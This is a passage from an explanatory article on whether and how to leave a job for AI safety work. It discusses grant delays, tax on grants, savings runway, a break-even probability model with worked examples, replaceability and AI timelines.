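Coefficient Giving warns that its funding decisions may take more than six weeks, and EA Funds has told applicants to expect slower replies while its new team settles in. Six weeks without a salary would cost the hypothetical switcher about $7,200, so someone who has already quit needs money for the wait as well as for the career change itself.

*Uncommon career advice* argues that applicants can plan around a long wait but not an uncertain one, so hearing after 35 days when you expected 30 is worse than hearing after 85 when you expected 90. The writer, who closed an AI safety organisation, had run out of funding before hearing back and lost sleep over when to send another follow-up email. A grantmaker replied that fixed rounds are difficult because some of the most valuable grants need very quick decisions and others take much longer to assess.

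Most of these complaints concern the Long-Term Future Fund, so they are weak evidence of how punctual the current programmes are. The writer's solution of setting a date and withdrawing the application if no decision has come by then would work with any funder, but it gives up any remaining chance of funding. A person living on savings could instead start looking for ordinary work on that date and leave the application open.

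One grant doesn't guarantee another. *Uncommon career advice* describes someone who received a year's funding for a project and was refused a second year. Funders normally give a career grant once, often for less than a year. Cecil Abungu, a lawyer who moved into AI governance, did get two from Coefficient Giving, but the second was for a PhD. If a switch takes eighteen months, as the urban planner's did, someone with nine months of funding has to find money for the other nine.

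Tax can reduce the value of a grant. BlueDot describes its award as a fellowship grant rather than a salary. It doesn't issue the forms that American employers and clients use to report payments, and it tells grantees to get tax advice in their own country. Grantees may still owe tax, which nobody will have withheld for them. If the hypothetical switcher had to pay 20% of the grant in tax, they would need $58,500 to have $46,800 left to live on.

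In most cases, switchers still have to save the return reserve themselves, because funders pay for the move into AI safety and their support usually ends before someone whose switch fails has found ordinary work again. If a grant covered the hypothetical switcher's full nine-month attempt after tax, they would still need $20,800 for the four-month reserve. At $4,500 a month, they could save that in five months instead of the fifteen they would need without a grant.

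## When leaving a job to try is worth the cost

Savings or a grant can support someone through a failed attempt, but the attempt still has to be worth the cost. In 2025 Dan MacKinlay, a research scientist at Australia's national science agency, published a model of this decision on the Effective Altruism Forum. It treats quitting to look for AI safety work as a gamble and calculates how likely success must be for quitting to be worthwhile.

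### The break-even probability

The model needs six numbers:

- λ, the number of suitable jobs a person can apply for in a year
- *p*, the chance that any one application succeeds
- ℓ, the runway in years
- *c*, the burn rate, or what a year without a salary costs, including lost pay as well as spending
- ΔU, how much better a year in the new job is than a year in the old one, in dollars, counting both the pay and the good the work does
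- ρ, the discount rate, or how much less a gain is worth for each year of delay

Successes arrive at a rate of λ*p* a year. Each is worth ΔU a year from then on, which comes to ΔU/ρ in total after discounting. A year of searching therefore brings an expected gain of λ*p*ΔU/ρ and costs *c*. The whole attempt is worth:

value = [(1 − e^(−(λp + ρ)ℓ)) ÷ (λp + ρ)] × (λpΔU/ρ − c)

The part in square brackets is the expected length of the search, discounted, and it is always positive. Whether the attempt is worth making depends on the second part, which is zero when *p* equals the break-even probability:

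p* = cρ ÷ (λΔU)

MacKinlay gives the example of Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties with six months of runway. She can apply for 24 jobs a year, and her burn rate is $50,000. Her discount rate is 1/3, roughly as if the new job would matter for three years. The job would cost her $78,000 a year in lower pay and lost donations. If she values the work itself at $100,000 a year, she gains $22,000 a year by taking it. She then breaks even if each application has a 3.2% chance of success (50,000 × 1/3 ÷ (24 × 22,000)).

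| Chance per application | Success within 6 months | Value of 6 months' trying | Success within 12 months | Value of 12 months' trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | −$14,900 | 21% | −$26,000 |
| 3% | 30% | −$1,000 | 51% | −$1,500 |
| 5% | 45% | +$10,200 | 70% | +$14,900 |

The formula for *p** doesn't include runway. A longer runway raises the chance of success, 1 − e^(−λpℓ), but it also puts more savings at risk. Someone with a 1% chance per application does worse with twelve months of savings than with six, because they spend more on a bad bet.

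The 3.2% looks more precise than it is, because Alice's gain is a small difference between two large numbers, one of which is a guess. If she values the new work at $90,000 instead of $100,000, her break-even probability rises to 5.8%. At $80,000 it is 35%, and below $78,000 she would lose out even if success were certain.

Her burn rate also looks low for someone who gives away $18,000 a year, roughly a tenth of her income. The hypothetical switcher from earlier would lose $9,700 a month by quitting, or $116,400 a year. Each month they would spend $5,200 from savings and miss out on saving another $4,500. With Alice's other figures, this person would need a 7.3% chance per application.

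The model also assumes that a person who fails goes straight back to their old job, which MacKinlay admits is optimistic. If Alice needed another four months to find work, her break-even probability would rise to about 4.5% for a six-month attempt and 3.7% for a twelve-month one. The threshold then depends on runway length, because a longer attempt is less likely to end in that four-month job search.

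### Rejections and stopping dates

The model treats applications as independent, which MacKinlay warns is optimistic. Suppose that half of applicants have a 6% chance per application and the other half have no chance at all. The average is still 3%, but about 26% find a job in the first six months. Among those who don't, only a third ever had a chance, so 17% succeed in the second six months. If applications were independent, the success rate would be 30% in both periods.

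The second half of a year's runway is therefore worth much less than the first, and a switcher needs a stopping date as well as savings. In the model, a switcher should stop when the average chance of success among similar people who are still looking falls below *p**. If Alice starts out two-thirds confident that she is in the 6% group, she should stop after about ten failed applications, or five months at her rate. The web developer who spent a year on machine learning later recommended four to six months. The agreement is partly luck, since the percentages here are invented, but both suggest that switchers should usually stop before the money runs out.

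Waiting for an offer is a slow way to find out whether you're a suitable candidate. Someone with a 6% chance per application would have a 54% chance of getting no offers from ten applications, so ten rejections are weak evidence. First-round results are more useful. If suitable candidates get past the first round 30% of the time, only 3% of them would fail to do so in ten attempts. Never getting past the first round is therefore a reason to worry much sooner than repeated rejections in the final round.

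It helps to choose the end date before quitting and to decide what would justify an extension, such as reaching a final round. Otherwise almost any encouraging email can seem like a reason to continue for another two months.

People can stop the unpaid search without giving up on the field. In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd advised people who get no offers to spend one or two years learning a useful skill in a startup, in government or in work on another cause. On the SuperDataScience podcast in July, he recommended having a plan B, a nearby alternative to switch to if the first choice fails, before falling back on plan Z.

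### Replaceability and donations

Alice's $100,000 is the value of all the work she would do in the new job. Her counterfactual impact, the difference she makes compared with whoever would otherwise have been hired, may be much smaller. How much smaller depends on how widely applicants differ.

In one version of MacKinlay's model, ability follows an exponential distribution, in which very strong applicants are rare and not dramatically better than the next best. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 jobs and employers pick the best 20. The average hire would do nearly five times as much good as the average applicant, but the gain over the person they displaced would only equal the good one average applicant would do. If hires do $100,000 of good a year, each adds about $20,000. This is less than the $78,000 Alice gives up, so she should stay where she is whatever her chances of being hired.

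In the other version, a few applicants are far better than the rest. Being hired from a large pool is then a sign of being one of those few, and the expected gap between the person hired and the runner-up grows with the pool. Nobody has measured which version is closer to the truth. The pool has certainly grown, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported a roughly twentyfold increase in MATS applications over three years.

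Both versions depend on the assumptions that employers can identify the best applicants and that somebody else would fill the job. In practice, selection is less reliable, so an offer is weaker evidence that someone is exceptional. But some employers say they can't find anyone suitable among hundreds of applicants, and a person who fills a job that would have stayed empty adds the full value of the work. To gauge how much difference they would make, a candidate with an offer can ask whether the organisation would immediately hire its second choice or run the search again if they declined.

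MacKinlay also argues that too many people may apply even if each makes a sensible choice. Another application is worthwhile for Alice if its expected gain is about $690 a year, while charities lose $18,000 a year in donations from her as she searches. In one example with a few exceptional applicants, the field does best with about 11,600 people competing for 24 jobs a year, but individuals have reason to keep joining until there are more than 178,000. These numbers are too extreme to be a forecast. The underlying problem is real, though, because organisations that encourage people to apply don't bear the losses from failed attempts.

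MacKinlay concludes that someone like Alice should donate instead, unless she has strong evidence both that a few applicants are far better than the rest and that she is one of them. A failed six-month attempt would cost her $25,000, which she could have donated without risking rejection.

This is a good argument for someone who would donate the money. Most people would keep much of it, and Todd originally argued for runway partly because unspent savings pay for retirement. At her current rate, Alice would give $9,000 over the six months, so $9,000 is the fairer comparison unless she commits to giving more.

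Donations can also fund work that the donor couldn't do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd gives the example of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR said it had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. But Todd thinks that changing career does even more good for people who can manage it.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* supports that view with an estimate that one additional early-career researcher does as much good each year as millions of dollars in donations to highly effective global health charities. The author later couldn't trace one of the inputs, warned that others were probably wrong, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what certain assumptions imply. The estimate also assumes the field has gained a researcher, while someone thinking of quitting their job has only a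 chance of becoming one. And if AI safety work is that valuable, donations that fund more of it may be valuable too.

No single dollar figure can settle for everyone whether leaving a job is worth it. One reader of MacKinlay's post gave only to animal charities and was considering a move into AI safety because their skills suited it better. Quitting would mean giving less to animal charities in order to work on AI safety, so the decision depends on how they compare the two causes.

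### When a funder says no

MacKinlay bluntly advises people who are turned down for a transition grant to stay in their current jobs. A refusal could be evidence that an informed outsider doubts the applicant's chances.

How strong a funder's decision is as evidence of an applicant's suitability for the field depends on how selective the funder is. Suppose an applicant thinks they have a 50% chance of being suited to the field, and that the funder approves 30% of suitable applicants and 5% of unsuitable ones. A grant would raise the 50% to 86%, but a refusal would lower it only to 42%, because the funder turns down most suitable applicants too. Some refusals result from a funder's rules on countries, part-time plans or other support rather than the applicant's ability. A funder could also have more good applicants than it has time or money for.

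A better reason for MacKinlay's advice is that the applicant would have to pay for the attempt themselves. If a grant covered the hypothetical switcher's $5,200 a month, their burn rate would fall to $4,500, the monthly savings they would give up by quitting, and their break-even probability would fall from 7.3% to 3.4%. Someone with a 5% chance per application should therefore quit with the grant and stay without it, even if they learned nothing about their abilities from the refusal.

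The advice is too strict for people who spend little each month or have new evidence, such as an invitation to a final interview. They can ask the funder for its reasons, though they may not get any.

### Testing the move while employed

A person who keeps their salary has a burn rate close to zero, so even a small chance of success can justify trying. Someone who applies for half as many jobs as Alice, but loses only $5,000 a year in other income, breaks even if each application has a 0.6% chance of success.

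According to *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, the urban planner had sent 21 applications by the end of 2024 and sent 27 more in the first four months of 2025. He got one job after about 50 rejections, which suggests a success rate of roughly 2%. That would have been too low for Alice, but he could keep applying because his old job was still paying him.

Commenters on LessWrong suggested that most people can find four to eight hours a week alongside a job. One commenter used about that much time to organise mentoring programmes and lead a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Beard recommends a couple of dozen hours of basic reading, which would take less than two months at half an hour a day. Conversations also fit around a job, and *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says people are more likely to find work in the field through them than through job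 boards.

Evening work is slower, though. At eight hours a week, the urban planner's first 740 hours of searching would have taken 21 months. Evenings are also a poor time to learn difficult technical material, particularly for parents, and evening work can't replace a full-time fellowship. But a few months of it can show whether someone likes the work and gets past the first round, the two things they most need to know before resigning. Some won't need to resign. MacKinlay and Todd both point out that people can sometimes do useful work on AI risk from their existing jobs, especially at technology companies.

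### The case for moving now

The most serious objection to this preparation is that there may not be time for it. In April 2025, Todd's *Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?* warned that AI could be speeding up science and automating skilled jobs within five years. In the May 2026 interview, Todd cited an estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark of a 60% chance that AI will automate its own research and development by the end of 2028. If the most important decisions come before then, someone who saves until 2028 may arrive too late.

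In the model, waiting fifteen months to save the full amount cuts the value of a worthwhile attempt by about a third at Alice's discount rate. Waiting five months, as someone with a grant might, cuts it by 13%. This is a strong reason to apply for grants and jobs while saving instead of afterwards.

Shorter timelines aren't automatically a reason to quit, because they also mean fewer years of useful work after getting hired. If Alice expected the new job to matter for eighteen months instead of three years, her break-even probability would double to 6.3%. To bring it back to 3.2%, she would have to value each year of the work at $122,000 instead of $100,000. People who want to move at once usually think the work is worth more when time is short, because few others are prepared and early decisions may be hard to reverse. They could be right, but their argument depends on that additional claim.

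Todd described three scenarios in the interview: automated AI research within a couple of years, the same in the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last decades. Early action may have the most influence in the first scenario, but many people will be far more capable if they have longer to prepare. Todd's compromise is to plan for a timeline slightly longer than the shortest. Qureshi (2026), the interviewer, summarised this as not everyone needing to bet on the shortest one. In *The Cognitive Revolution*'s "Your Biggest Lever", Todd suggests asking when your own impact will peak instead of when advanced AI will arrive.

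A first-year university student worked through a similar choice on the Effective Altruism Forum, using invented numbers. In the student's example, rushing into research achieves 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, while staying in education achieves 0 if timelines are short and 50 if they are medium. With these numbers, rushing is better only if the student is more than about 91% sure that timelines are short.

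The result depends almost entirely on the 50. An experienced operations manager may have little to gain from more preparation. Suppose moving now achieved 5 units whether timelines were short or long, while waiting achieved nothing if they were short and 8 if they were long. Moving now would then be better if the chance of short timelines were above 37.5%. This fits Todd's view that established people can focus more on the short scenario, but they are often the ones with mortgages and children.

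The recent graduate who gave up on applications gave a different reason for urgency, arguing that repeated applications teach people to look competent, while directly helping an existing project is useful immediately and may lead to a job. That seems right about how to spend an unpaid month, and helping a project may raise the chance of success more than another ten applications would. But the post assumes a sufficient financial safety net, and people could start much of the work it recommends in the evenings while still employed.

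Fast progress in AI also makes leaving a job riskier, because finding another one may be harder. Todd thinks 10% unemployment is quite likely and could arrive suddenly. In Todd's example, AI's share of a job grows eightfold each year, going from 0.5% to 32% in two years. Todd adds that partial automation often raises employment, so nobody can be sure which jobs will be hard to return to. A commenter on *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* thought savings become more valuable if your job is about to be automated, though being able to change direction may be worth even more.

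A software engineer whose job may disappear in a year gives up less future income by quitting than someone with a secure job at the same salary, but also has a weaker fallback if the switch fails. Someone who expects rapid automation should probably set aside more savings for a possible return to their old field and start looking for AI safety work sooner, which is easiest while they still have a salary.

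### People with dependants

One LessWrong commenter advised anyone with dependants, or without a safety net from their family or country, to concentrate on earning money. They could save enough to fund their own work later or, if that would take too long, donate perhaps 10% of their income to support someone else's.

MacKinlay's model understates the case for this advice because it treats every dollar as equally valuable. For a parent with $25,000 in the bank, losing all of it could mean missing rent, while gaining another $25,000 would mostly make life more comfortable. A bet that breaks even in expected dollars would be bad for that family. They need a much higher chance of success than *p**, or an attempt whose whole cost they can afford to lose.

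Another commenter doubted that saving to fund yourself makes sense if AI is advancing quickly. Money donated today pays for work years earlier than savings would, and a recipient who has already convinced a grantmaker has some evidence of ability that the saver lacks. This argument is hard to rebut for someone who cares only about impact and has no reason to think they would be good at the work. Someone with strong evidence of fit has more reason to save for their own attempt.

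Saving money first doesn't make any single application more likely to succeed, so a parent who saves for three years and then finds that no employer will interview them has waited for nothing. Sending a few applications in the first year would take some evenings and could show whether the saving is worthwhile.
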